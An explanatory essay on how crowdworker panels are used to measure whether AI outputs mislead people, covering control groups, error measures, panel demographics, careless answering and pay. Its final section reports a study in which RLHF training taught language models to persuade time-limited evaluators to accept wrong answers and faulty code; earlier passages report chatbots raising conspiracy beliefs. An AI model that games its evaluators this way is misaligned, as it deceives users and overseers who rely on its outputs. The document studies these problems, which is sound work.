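# How well crowdworker panels represent the people AI outputs may mislead

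## What a panel of paid readers measures

An AI system misleads a person when its output leaves them with a less accurate belief than they would otherwise have held. The output may be a chatbot's answer to a medical question, a summary of a news story or a long conversation about politics. Fact-checkers can establish whether its statements are true, but not whether it misleads, because people may disbelieve a false statement or can draw a false conclusion from a selection of true ones. So researchers also test outputs on people, usually recruited and paid over the internet.

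A *receiver* is a person who forms beliefs from reading an AI's output or talking with the AI. A *crowdworker* is a person paid per task through an online platform such as Prolific, Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), CloudResearch Connect or Upwork. A study's *panel* is the group of crowdworkers who serve as its receivers. The *target users* are the people who will receive the output in real use and about whom the researchers want to draw a conclusion, such as the patients who use a medical chatbot. Drawing that conclusion from a panel is difficult because the panel and the target users are rarely the same people.

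### The basic experiment

Researchers start with a claim they already know to be true or false, so they can tell whether an AI output moves a reader's belief toward the truth or away from it. They ask each reader how strongly they believe the claim, show the output, and ask again. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) ran a simple version with GPT-3, now a very old language model. Each of 1,192 American crowdworkers saw 20 trivia statements or news headlines, about half of them true, and rated each one on a slider from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). The AI then labelled the statement true or false, wrongly in about half the cases, and gave some of the readers a reason. Readers could then move the slider again. It started at their earlier rating, so those who left it alone were counted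 as not having changed their minds. The researchers measured accuracy as the distance between the rating and the truth.

Newer experiments replace the single line of feedback with a conversation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. The first of their four experiments used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, average belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false, so nearly all of that rise was movement away from the truth. The chatbot could raise belief without making many false statements. In the quarter of conversations where its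 claims were most accurate, belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments, respectively.

Beliefs can also drift without any output, simply because someone has asked about them twice. Researchers can subtract this drift by using a *control condition*, a comparison group that gets no output or a neutral or accurate one. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had their control group chat with an AI about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs as companions, using three topics so that the comparison would not depend on any one of them. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), half the participants talked with an AI about their conspiracy belief, a quarter received static information and a quarter had an irrelevant conversation. The four experiments on promoting conspiracies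 had no such group. Costello and colleagues left it out because beliefs in earlier control groups had hardly changed in the same set-up. That is sensible, but it assumes that each new panel drifts as little as the earlier ones did.

*Measured misleadingness* is how much further from the truth receivers' reported beliefs are after the output than under the control condition. To put a number on it, write a receiver's belief as a probability b between 0 and 1, and the truth as t, where t is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The squared error of the belief is (b − t)². Then

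measured misleadingness = average (b − t)² after the output − average (b − t)² under the control condition

A positive value means the output moved receivers' beliefs away from the truth. Suppose the claim is false and belief in it moves from 0.40 to 0.65. The error rises by 0.2625, from 0.40² = 0.16 to 0.65² = 0.4225. If the control group stays at 0.40, the output's measured misleadingness is 0.2625. If the control group drifts up to 0.45, its error is 0.2025 and the output's measured misleadingness falls to 0.22.

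Squaring gives more weight to confident errors. Moving a receiver's belief in a false claim from 0.40 to 0.65 adds 0.2625 to the squared error, while moving it from 0.65 to 0.90 adds 0.3875. Researchers compute the error for each receiver before averaging, which also affects the result. If two receivers start at 0.40 and only one moves, to 0.90, their average belief is 0.65, the same as if both had moved to 0.65. But their average error is (0.81 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.485 instead of 0.4225. Most papers report the mean shift in belief, which hides this difference. In the first conspiracy experiment, the average shifts for and against the theory were about the same size, yet 16% of receivers moved by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

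When a question has two possible answers, researchers can instead count how often people change their minds. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions, discuss some of them with a chatbot and answer again. A chatbot that had always argued for the wrong answer still persuaded people 48% of the time when nobody told them the right answers along the way.

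### Misled, mistaken about the output, or merely not helped

Many studies ask participants to judge whether an answer is correct or how believable a claim looks, but never measure what they end up believing about the world. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), for example, American adults on Prolific rated the believability of 20 claims, 13 of them false, on a seven-point scale. For AI answers, the natural statistic is the *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong answers that participants judge to be correct.

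A high false acceptance rate does not imply that anyone has been misled. Someone who already believes a falsehood will accept an AI answer that repeats it. This raises the false acceptance rate but not measured misleadingness, because the answer did not create the belief. Researchers who study reliance on AI advice score this case in different ways, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) shows in a review of 22 experiments. When a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer are all wrong, the traditional method counts the person as over-relying on the AI. A method from 2023 leaves the case out, since the person and the AI may have made the same mistake independently. Ten of the 22 experiments used each method, so two papers that both report "over-reliance" may not have counted the same thing.

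People's opinions of an output also do not reliably indicate its effect. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, receivers rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 against 3.84 on a five-point scale) and thought the two chatbots about equally unbiased. Across all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the chatbot followed its instructions, the preference was reversed. Which chatbot receivers preferred therefore depended on the experiment, while the chatbot that argued for the theories generally raised belief in them.

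An output can also fail to help someone without leaving them worse off. Jones and colleagues print a conversation in which a participant keeps an incorrect answer although the chatbot has explained the correct one. The output's misleadingness is correctly zero when the control group got no output, but it may be above zero when the control group got an accurate one. Suppose belief in a false claim starts at 0.40 and the control group reads a good article that brings it down to 0.10, for an error of 0.01. A useless output that leaves belief at 0.40, with an error of 0.16, then scores 0.15 and looks mildly deceptive. An accurate control is the right choice for someone who must decide between two sources of information. To find out whether an output did damage, researchers need a control group that got nothing or something neutral.

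### Where the panels come from

*Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (Cohen, Lempert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crowdsourcing platforms from panel services. On a crowdsourcing platform, people sign up directly and choose from a list of studies that gives the task, the time and the cash payment for each. MTurk was the first such platform that researchers used widely. Many academics later left it for Prolific because they doubted the quality of its data, according to *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026). Prolific does not share its participant pool with other companies, and in 2024 it guaranteed participants at least $8.00 or £6.00 an hour, according to its *Get high-quality, 100% human data in minutes*. CloudResearch used to filter MTurk's workers and has since built its own pool, Connect.

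Panel services work more like marketplaces, reselling access to respondents whom other firms have recruited. The best known is Lucid, which Cint absorbed in late 2021 and which supplied the panels for the conspiracy experiments. Instead of letting people browse for studies, the service approaches existing members of survey panels with a particular study and decides what they get for it, so the researcher may not know what a receiver earned. Several panel providers bid for each study, so one sample can mix people from several sources, and the next study may draw on different ones. In return, the researcher gets large samples and control over their makeup. Lucid collects basic demographic facts from everyone it sends to a study, and Coppock and McClellan (2019) recommended it to social scientists partly because it can fill quotas to match the census. *Representativeness and Response Validity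 Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (2026) reports that quota samples of this kind resemble the population more closely but often give less valid answers.

Freelance sites such as Upwork are a third source. A client posts a job, chooses among the applicants and agrees on a price with each. Recruiting a thousand ordinary readers this way is slow, but it is practical for finding a dozen nurses or programmers.

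None of these routes produces a cross-section of the public. Prolific's *Don't let participant recruitment slow your research down* puts its pool at more than 200,000 active participants. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) counted 101,954 active workers from that pool in the United States, 53,504 in the United Kingdom and 12,785 in Canada, which leaves comparatively few for the rest of the world. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) describes a German survey in June 2026 that had 6,032 eligible people to invite. Researchers who recruit internationally can end up with an odd mixture of countries. South Africans, for example, were noticeably over-represented in the experiments of *SCOOTER* (2025).

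Prolific's workers tend to be young. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 of them in July 2026, mostly in Britain and without demographic quotas. Of these, 17.4% were 55 or older, compared with more than a third of adults in each of the three countries. Marketplace samples can instead skew old. The receivers in the first two conspiracy experiments, who were recruited through Cint, had a mean age of about 59.

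Both kinds of platform underrepresent people with no schooling beyond high school. In data that Cohen and colleagues collected in 2021 from people who had passed attention checks, about 10% of the Prolific participants and 22% of those from the marketplace Qualtrics Panels had no more than a high school education. Pew Research Center had found an average of 21% across ten survey samples in 2016, roughly half the share among American adults. The researchers who ran the German survey expected their respondents to be young, highly educated and left-leaning too. A panel's demographics can also change quickly, as those of Prolific's whole pool did in July 2021 after a blogger recommended the site to an audience of mostly young women as a way to make money.

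### What matching by age and sex leaves out

Research on how people use AI advice depends heavily on such panels. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowdworkers, with an average of 309 participants per study. Some gave crowdworkers tasks that professionals normally do, such as deciding on drug prescriptions (two experiments) and predicting whether offenders would reoffend (one). In 45% of the studies, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise, and half of the papers acknowledge the limitation. The review covers only experiments with an objective measure of appropriate reliance, and most of these involved choosing between fixed answers, so its proportions may not apply to studies of conversational chatbots. But the conversational experiments described above also recruited from Prolific, Cint and CloudResearch, except for Jones and colleagues'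 first experiment, which used undergraduates.

The usual remedy is to set quotas or weight the answers so that the panel matches the country on sex, age and ethnicity. But Pew found that how closely a sample matched the public on sex, age, race, ethnicity and education did not strongly predict how accurate its survey estimates were.

There is more direct evidence for studies of misleading AI. Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments and used a machine-learning method to find which receiver characteristics predicted how far the chatbot could move people. Age, race, religiosity and political identification showed no reliable association, but trust in AI did. For receivers one standard deviation higher in trust, the gap between the effects of arguing for a theory and arguing against it was about 5.4 points wider. The gap was 4.2 points narrower for frequent users of AI and 1.6 points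 narrower for more educated people. Quotas on age and race would therefore have balanced the panel on traits that made no detectable difference, without controlling for trust in AI or experience with it. Crowdworkers may well be unusual in both, given that about 63% of the Prolific workers in Sehgal and colleagues' survey used ChatGPT at least weekly.

That list of traits is not settled, because it comes from people who were already undecided about a conspiracy theory. Danry and colleagues, who used headlines and trivia, found that neither a reflective thinking style nor level of trust in AI reliably protected people from deceptive explanations. The traits that matter probably vary with the subject of the output, and prior knowledge is an obvious candidate for many subjects. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), a study of ways to help people spot fraudulent links in emails, had an American panel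 whose ethnic make-up was fairly close to the country's. But 75% of the panel rated themselves as familiar with email scams, and earlier security research on Prolific had found that participants used technology more, and knew more about it, than the general population. That difference matters far more than ethnicity in a test of whether people fall for fraudulent links.

The same applies when the target users are a narrow group rather than the general public. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a chatbot misleads people newly diagnosed with diabetes. It could recruit a panel that matches its patients in age and sex. But most of the panelists would have no diagnosis, no doctor's explanation to compare with the chatbot's, and no treatment that depended on getting the right answer.

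## Careless and practised answering

Even a well-matched panel will include people who click through without reading the output, because that is the quickest way to get paid. The output cannot mislead them, but the researchers still count their answers.

### How inattention changes the result

Suppose researchers ask whether a false claim is true. Among attentive receivers, 30% say yes in the control condition and 55% say yes after the output, a difference of 25 points. Now suppose one participant in five answers yes or no at random. Half of these careless participants say yes in either condition, which adds 10 points to both groups. The attentive four-fifths contribute 24 points in the control condition (0.8 × 30) and 44 points after the output (0.8 × 55). The researchers therefore see 34% and 54%, a difference of 20 points instead of 25, although the attentive receivers are as easy to mislead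 as before.

If the careless fifth always says yes, it adds 20 points to each group's acceptance rate instead of 10. The difference between the groups is still 20 points, but the measured acceptance rate after the output is 64%.

| What the careless fifth does | Control condition | After the output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (everyone is attentive) | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| Answers at random | 34% | 54% | 20 points |
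| Always says yes | 44% | 64% | 20 points |
| Always says no | 24% | 44% | 20 points |

In general, if q is the careless share and r is the rate at which careless people say yes, then

observed rate = (1 − q) × attentive rate + q × r

The last term is the same in both conditions, so it cancels when researchers subtract one from the other:

observed difference = (1 − q) × attentive difference

The same holds for the squared-error measure. An output that scores 0.2625 for misleadingness among attentive receivers would score 0.21 on a panel where one-fifth of the people answered carelessly.

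Researchers who run a study without a control condition have no such protection. They would see only the 64% and might report that the output had misled nearly two-thirds of its readers, when 30% of attentive people would have accepted the claim anyway. Carelessness also makes comparisons between panels unreliable. The output in the example would score 22.5 points on a panel with 10% careless members and 15 points on one with 40%, so a researcher who switched to a worse panel could easily conclude that the model had become safer. Carelessness also costs money, because detecting a 20-point difference as reliably as a 25-point one takes roughly 56% more participants.

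The formula assumes that careless people answer the same way in both conditions, but they may not. Some may skip the reasoning, glance at the AI's verdict and copy it. If the careless fifth answers at random in the control condition but repeats the AI's "true" after the output, the researchers see 34% and 64%. That 30-point difference is larger than the true effect on attentive receivers. Inattention usually makes an effect look smaller, but it can make the effect look larger when the output has a conspicuous verdict.

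Careless answers can badly distort raw rates in polls. When hardly anyone holds a belief, careless respondents can make up most of the people who seem to hold it. In December 2023, a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov appeared to show that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. The finding made international news but was almost certainly wrong, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). Keeter (2024), in *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, used the poll to show how samples of paid volunteers can misrepresent young people in particular. In another such survey, 12% of adults under 30 said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, according to Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud*.

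### Yes-saying and belief in misinformation

*Acquiescence bias* is the habit of answering yes, true or agree regardless of the question. To measure it, survey researchers write a claim and its opposite and give each participant one of the two at random. For example, one person judges "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and another judges the statement that he did not. If everyone reads carefully, the share who call the first statement true should match the share who call the second false.

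In 2020, Hill and Roberts measured yes-saying on a Lucid panel, using true and false stories from the 2016 American election. They found that it could inflate the apparent number of believers in some conspiracy theories by more than 50%. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, 2026) reanalysed the data and confirmed that main result, but also found a coding error. Lucid had recorded "none of the above" on the education question as −3105, and the original analysis had treated this as a real level of schooling. Dropping the 14 people with that code, out of 2,055, reversed the association between education and yes-saying. People with postgraduate degrees then appeared the most prone to it, which contradicts decades of earlier research.

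To find out why, Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 2,193 people from the same marketplace, now called Cint, and 3,036 from Bovitz–Forthright, a panel with a better record for quality. The positive wording raised agreement by 14.7 points in the original data, 11.7 points in the new Cint sample and 4.9 points in the Bovitz sample. The odd result for postgraduates reappeared only on Cint, where people who claimed a postgraduate degree were nearly 25 points more likely to accept a false story about pets in Springfield, Ohio, when the wording was positive. On Bovitz, the wording made no significant difference to answers on that item, and belief in the story fell with education, from about 35% to 25%. The researchers concluded that inattentive and dishonest participants, some of whom had probably invented their degrees, had produced the pattern.

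These gaps give a rough estimate of how many people say yes to everything. Such people endorse the positive version and never reject the negative one, so if wording does not affect anyone else, the gap equals their share of the panel, which would be about 12% on Cint and 5% on Bovitz. People who answer at random do not affect the gap, so the careless share may be considerably higher. Randomising the wording also corrects much of the distortion. In the earlier example, the fifth who always say yes raise acceptance after the output to 64% when the question is "Is this true?" and lower it to 44% when it is "Is this false?" The average is 54%, the same as if those people had answered at random. Cruz and colleagues prefer to show both versions and ask which is more likely to be true.

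Careless answering can also create false moderators, meaning traits that seem to change how strongly an output misleads. Suppose 40% of the people who claim a postgraduate degree are careless, compared with 10% of everyone else, and the output moves attentive people in both groups by 25 points but doesn't move careless people's answers. The observed effect is then 15 points for people claiming postgraduate degrees and 22.5 for the rest, so education seems to protect people even though it has no effect. The experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, which drew on the same marketplace, found a slightly smaller effect among more educated receivers. That result may well be real, because having to type a conversation probably deters people who only want to click, but it would be more convincing if the panel provider had verified the degrees.

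The problem is worse when researchers recruit people with an uncommon trait. Suppose a hospital asks 1,000 panelists whether they have diabetes. If 50 are yes-sayers, who answer yes to everything, and 10% of the other 950 have the condition, the hospital gets 145 "patients". Yes-sayers make up 34% of these recruits but only 5% of the panel. A 25-point effect would shrink to about 16 points. For a condition that affects 1% of people, yes-sayers would make up 84% of the recruits. *Effects of Excluding Those Who Report Having “Syndomitis” or “Chekalism”* reports a real case in which 1,708 of 6,832 MTurk participants, or 25%, said they had a health condition that the researchers had made up. All of them had at least a 95% success rate on 500 earlier tasks.

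### How much quality varies between platforms

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison. The researchers recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms and scored the human answers on seven behavioural measures. Direct panels, which recruit and manage their own members, did better than hybrid platforms on nearly every measure, and hybrids did better than marketplaces. These differences between platform types were several times larger than any effect of AI agents or AI-assisted answers.

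Prolific, which runs a direct panel and so has an obvious interest in the ranking, paid for the study and employs its lead author, Andrew Gordon. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a second author is also an employee and a third used to advise the company. Prolific's chief executive, Bradley (2026), writes in *The AI agent debate in online research* that each respondent in the study who met a 90% quality threshold cost $8.26 on direct panels and $74.43 on marketplaces. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who declined to join the project, objects that outsiders cannot test the company's detection tool, though this mostly concerns the count of AI agents, not the quality of human answers. The study also used only participants with high approval ratings, so it may overstate answer quality on platforms where researchers recruit without that filter.

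Researchers connected with Prolific once published a comparison that Prolific won, and CloudResearch pointed out that they had switched off many of its quality filters. They then added a second study with the filters on. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, cite this dispute as a reason for running their own comparison, which no platform funded. They gave the same survey to about 500 people from each of five sources: MTurk, MTurk with CloudResearch's filters, Prolific, the marketplace Qualtrics, and their university's psychology students. To count as "high-quality", a respondent had to fail no more than one of five attention checks, take at least three minutes, have a unique location and meet several other criteria. Prolific had the highest share of these respondents (68%), followed by filtered MTurk (62%), Qualtrics and the students (both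 53%) and unfiltered MTurk (26%). The overall ranking therefore does not depend on Prolific's own research, although the paper is more than three years old.

One of the study's measures comes close to what matters in a study of AI output. Everyone watched one of three 75-second videos and later picked the description that matched it. On Prolific 83% chose correctly, compared with 52% on MTurk. Guessers would be right a third of the time, so about 75% of the Prolific participants and 28% of those on MTurk probably knew what they had watched. Some may have watched and forgotten, so these shares probably underestimate attention. If they were accurate, a 25-point effect would shrink to 19 points on Prolific and 7 on MTurk.

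The same survey measured belief in conspiracy theories on a five-point scale. Unfiltered MTurk workers averaged 3.26, while the other four groups averaged between 2.43 and 2.61. CloudResearch drew its participants from the same workforce, so its filters alone lowered the average by 0.8 points, to 2.46. All 15 statements on the scale describe conspiracy theories, so a person who agrees with everything scores as a committed believer. Much of the apparent credulity on MTurk was probably the result of workers agreeing with statements regardless of content.

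These percentages depend partly on the criteria used. *Caution when Crowdsourcing* (2025) applied stricter criteria and classed only 43% of Prolific participants and 10% of MTurk participants as high quality. Criteria can also exclude people for reasons other than carelessness. Webb and Tangney (2022) reported that over 97% of their 529 MTurk respondents were unusable. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, found that 193 of these people were ineligible and 60 had not finished the study. Together, these two groups make up nearly half the sample, and they may not have answered any questions carelessly.

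### What attention checks catch and miss

An attention check is a question asked only to show whether the participant is reading. Some checks dictate the answer, such as "choose strongly disagree for this item". Others ask about an earlier part of the survey or offer an answer that no honest person could give. The checks vary widely in difficulty. In the survey by Douglas and colleagues, more than 98% of MTurk workers could multiply three by four and leave a box blank when asked. Only 76% remembered a colour mentioned in the consent form, compared with 99% on Prolific. A panel can therefore pass the easy checks almost perfectly and still have paid little attention to the material.

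Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, showed that a lot of careless answering can get past ordinary screening. He gave participants 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one should disagree with the other, and most pairs were negatively correlated on Prolific and CloudResearch Connect. On MTurk, 26 of the 27 pairs were positively correlated. Random answers would have produced correlations near zero, so many of these workers must have given similar answers to every statement. Some careless participants pick the same option every time, while others alternate between "agree" and "strongly agree" to avoid detection.

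Kay then removed people who answered too fast, chose the same option for more than half the survey in a row, or missed at least two of the four questions that told them which answer to choose. This removed 47% of the MTurk sample, but two-thirds of the contradictory pairs were still positively correlated. When only workers with long records and approval rates above 95% were recruited, more of them failed the screening (61%), and about a quarter of the pairs were still positively correlated among those who passed. Approval rates are a weak filter because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, academics normally pay everyone who finishes, so a careless worker can keep a high approval rate.

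*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested ways to remove what pollsters call bogus respondents, people who make no effort to answer truthfully, from a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 American adults recruited through Cint's marketplace. One method used four trap questions, such as whether people used a non-existent social network called Fizzypress or had visited the International Space Station. Another was CloudResearch's automated prescreening, which combines a few short questions with technical checks on the device. A third kept only people whose name and address matched a commercial file of registered voters. Mercer judged each method by how many of the remaining people said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions, and by how much more often they chose an answer when it was listed first.

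| Screening method | Share removed | Yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | Average gain from being listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 7 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 3 points |
| Automated prescreening | 48% | 2% | 4 points |
| Voter-file matching | 64% | 12% | 9 points |

Voter-file matching made the sample worse because honest people often refused to give their names, while some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter. Prescreening removed more than twice as many people as the trap questions did, but the sample was no cleaner on these two measures, so prescreening probably removed many honest participants. Even after the trap questions, the first answer listed kept a 3-point advantage. A study that always lists "true" above "false" could therefore still overstate belief, which is easy to avoid by shuffling the order.

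Mercer also found that bogus respondents' answers do not cancel each other out. Those with the most obvious quality problems claimed to have voted for Donald Trump by a margin of about 30 points, whichever candidate was listed first. In an earlier Pew study about the 2020 election, similar respondents had favoured Joe Biden by at least as much. Both times, they seem to have picked the winner. Careless respondents may be following some cue, so researchers cannot assume that their answers add only random error.

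Attention checks can also flag participants who are answering carefully. Douglas and colleagues cite an example in which some participants answered the statement "All my friends are aliens" thoughtfully, but in ways that researchers would have marked as wrong. They also cite evidence that attention checks change the experience of taking a survey. This matters particularly for research on deception, because a trick question just before the output may put receivers on guard against being deceived.

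### Why exclusions should come before the output

When researchers drop everyone who fails a check for careless answering, the timing of the check determines whether the comparison is still fair. They assign people to conditions at random so that the groups are alike at the start. If they later exclude people for something the AI output can affect, the groups may no longer be alike.

Suppose half the attentive receivers in the first example are careful readers and half are hasty. Careful readers accept the false claim 20% of the time in the control condition and 40% after the output. Hasty readers accept it 40% and 70% of the time, so the averages are 30% and 55%, as before. Suppose also that the output is long and an attention check follows it. Half the hasty readers who got the output lose patience and fail the check, but nobody in the control group fails. The output group then has 25 hasty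 readers for every 50 careful ones, and its average acceptance is (50 × 40 + 25 × 70) / 75 = 50%. The control group's average is still 30%, so the effect appears to be 20 points instead of 25.

The bias can also go the other way. If the output annoys careful readers so much that half of them quit, the remaining output group accepts the claim 60% of the time and the effect appears to be 30 points. Dropping out has the same consequence as failing a check, so studies of long chatbot conversations are especially prone to this bias when the control group has a shorter or more pleasant task. Researchers can look for it by comparing how many people each condition loses, but equal numbers do not rule it out, since each condition could lose a different kind of person.

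A check before the output avoids this bias. If it removes half the hasty readers from both conditions, acceptance is 26.7% in the control group and 50% after the output. The 23.3-point effect is correct for the people who remain, though they are more careful as a group than the original panel. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting broadly for a preliminary study and inviting only those who answered it well to the main one. In research on misleading output, this also helps by separating the trick questions from the output, perhaps by several days. A question about the output's content is still worth asking to learn how closely people read, but not to decide whom to remove.

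### Practised participants

Many people who pass every check have had a lot of practice at taking surveys. In the survey by Douglas and colleagues, the median participant reported taking 40 surveys in the past week on filtered MTurk, 15 on unfiltered MTurk, 13.5 on Prolific, 5 on Qualtrics and 2 among the students. The first three groups had to have completed at least 100 surveys to take part, a common requirement that selects for experience. These self-reports are rough, since the same Prolific participants reported a median of 170 surveys for the whole year, which they would have passed in 13 weeks at their stated weekly rate. Conjointly's *How do different research panels compare for participants in 2026?* (2026) found members of the Dynata panel who claimed to complete as many as 800 surveys a month.

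Browsing histories are better evidence of how often people take surveys than their memories are. Among Americans who shared their histories with researchers in 2018 and 2019, survey sites accounted for 55% of all web visits in a Lucid sample, 24% in a YouGov sample and 10% in a sample recruited through Facebook. People willing to sell their browsing histories may also be unusually keen on paid surveys, so the true shares could be lower. The heaviest survey-takers worked faster than the others, but their answers were about as stable over time. Two experimental treatments in the Lucid sample also had similar effects on heavy and light survey-takers. Experienced survey-takers are therefore not necessarily careless, and excluding them would not in itself rid a panel of careless answers.

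Repeating the same material is more of a problem. In *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* (2015), Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues had people complete the same 12 tasks twice, between a few days and a month apart. The effects were markedly smaller the second time, especially for people who had switched conditions. Such repetition may be common on marketplaces. In the browsing data, 72% of the Lucid participants returned to at least one questionnaire after an hour or more, though some may only have been trying to finish it. A participant who first sees a trivia item in the control condition and later sees an AI argue for the wrong answer has had time to look up the right one. Familiar puzzles also spoil tests of reflective thinking, because people can score well from memory.

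Deception studies may also make participants suspicious. Researchers who show people false output normally tell them so at the end, and participants learn that chatbots in paid studies sometimes give false answers. If a fifth of the panel has learned this and disregards the AI's arguments, a 25-point effect falls to 20 points, as it would if those people had not been reading. But they read closely and pass every attention check, so screening for carelessness will not find them. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about a rash has no such reason to expect deception, so a suspicious panel would understate the danger to that person. It is uncertain how common this suspicion is. Researchers can ask about it after the final belief question, and they can ask the platform to exclude people who took part in their own earlier studies, but they usually cannot exclude people who took part in other researchers'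 studies.

### Real users skim too

Screening can produce a panel that reads more closely than people ordinarily do. Christine Cuskley, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Pluses and Pitfalls of Online Research*, asks researchers to imagine doing a repetitive 40-minute task in small type in their living room. She says most people would do badly, and the fault may lie with the task. Chatbot users skim answers for similar reasons, so a panel that excludes everyone who skims may understate how often the output misleads its target users.

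In the example, the output raised acceptance by 20 points among careful readers and 30 among hasty ones. A strict check that removed every hasty reader would leave a measured effect of 20 points. If four out of five target users are hasty, the effect on them is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 28 points, so the study would miss more than a quarter of it. Whether removing hasty readers understates or overstates the effect depends on where the misleading part is. A skimmer who reads a confident opening sentence and misses the qualification below it is easier to mislead than a careful reader, but a skimmer may never reach an error in the fourth paragraph.

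This is a good argument against demanding checks, but not against removing bogus respondents. A skimmer has read something and formed a belief from it, as a target user would. Someone who claims to use Fizzypress and to have visited the International Space Station is probably not reporting beliefs at all, and no group of target users answers like that. Trap questions remove these bogus respondents and mostly spare skimmers, whereas memory tests and minimum reading times remove both. Researchers can also time everyone on an unrelated passage before showing them the output, then report the output's effect separately for fast and slow readers. If the two effects differ, the result for the whole panel depends on its mix of readers, and bonuses or other incentives that make people read more closely will change it.

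## Pay, time limits and effort

Most crowdworkers earn a fixed fee per study, so their hourly pay depends on how fast they finish. Finishing a $2 study in five minutes instead of ten raises their pay from $12 an hour to $24. Checking whether an AI's answer is right takes time and adds nothing to the fee, though some people check anyway, out of curiosity or because they worry that the researcher will reject careless work.

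### What a receiver gains by checking

An accuracy bonus does give them a reason, though often a weak one. Suppose a receiver gets a bonus B for a correct final answer and will accept what the AI says unless a check turns up an error. Let w be the chance, in the receiver's opinion, that the AI is wrong, d the chance that a check would expose the error and reveal the right answer, and c the value of the time the check takes. Checking then pays if

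w × d × B > c

A worker who values time at $12 an hour loses 60 cents by spending three minutes on a check. If the worker thinks one AI answer in five is wrong and expects to catch 80% of the errors, the bonus has to exceed $3.75 per question (0.60 / 0.16) for checking to be worthwhile. Panels rarely pay close to that. In Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Prolific workers received £2.25 plus a bonus of up to £3 for 30 decisions about whether to rely on an AI, so the bonus averaged at most 10p per decision.

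In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) review earlier research and report that over-reliance on AI often reflects this kind of cost-benefit trade-off. They add that people rely on the AI less when they have to commit to an answer before seeing its advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combined that approach with a bonus of up to 20% of the participation fee for correct answers given both before and after the advice. It argued that participants who see the question and the advice together have less reason to engage, which can make over-reliance look artificially high.

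Pay and time limits can each raise or lower measured misleadingness. A flat fee encourages haste, which, like other inattention, can change the result in either direction. A bonus for correct answers encourages some receivers to look for errors. But a receiver who expects to be right 60% of the time alone, and thinks the AI is right 80% of the time, maximises the expected bonus by copying the AI, including when it is wrong. The bonus also rewards looking up the answer elsewhere, perhaps with another chatbot. A time limit prevents thorough checking, but it can also end a conversation before the chatbot has persuaded the receiver.

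### Three minutes per question

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that combined generous bonuses with tight time limits. The researchers studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of training a model to produce outputs that people, or a program imitating people, rate highly. They suspected that this would teach models to look right without being right, so they compared each model's outputs on 250 reading questions and 250 programming problems before and after this training.

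For the reading questions, they hired 35 people through Upwork, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each evaluator saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The evaluators could therefore search the passage but not read all of it. The reference answers came from people with no time limit.

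For the programming problems, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests.

Evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgement on a reading question and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Someone who used the full three minutes each time therefore earned between $30 and $60 an hour, several times the usual rate on Prolific. The evaluators still accepted many wrong answers, and far more after the training.

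| Task and source of the training reward | False acceptance rate, before and after | All judgements that were wrong, before and after | Evaluators who did worse after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, rewards based on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 71% |
| Reading, rewards based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 76% |
| Programming, rewards for passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 90% |

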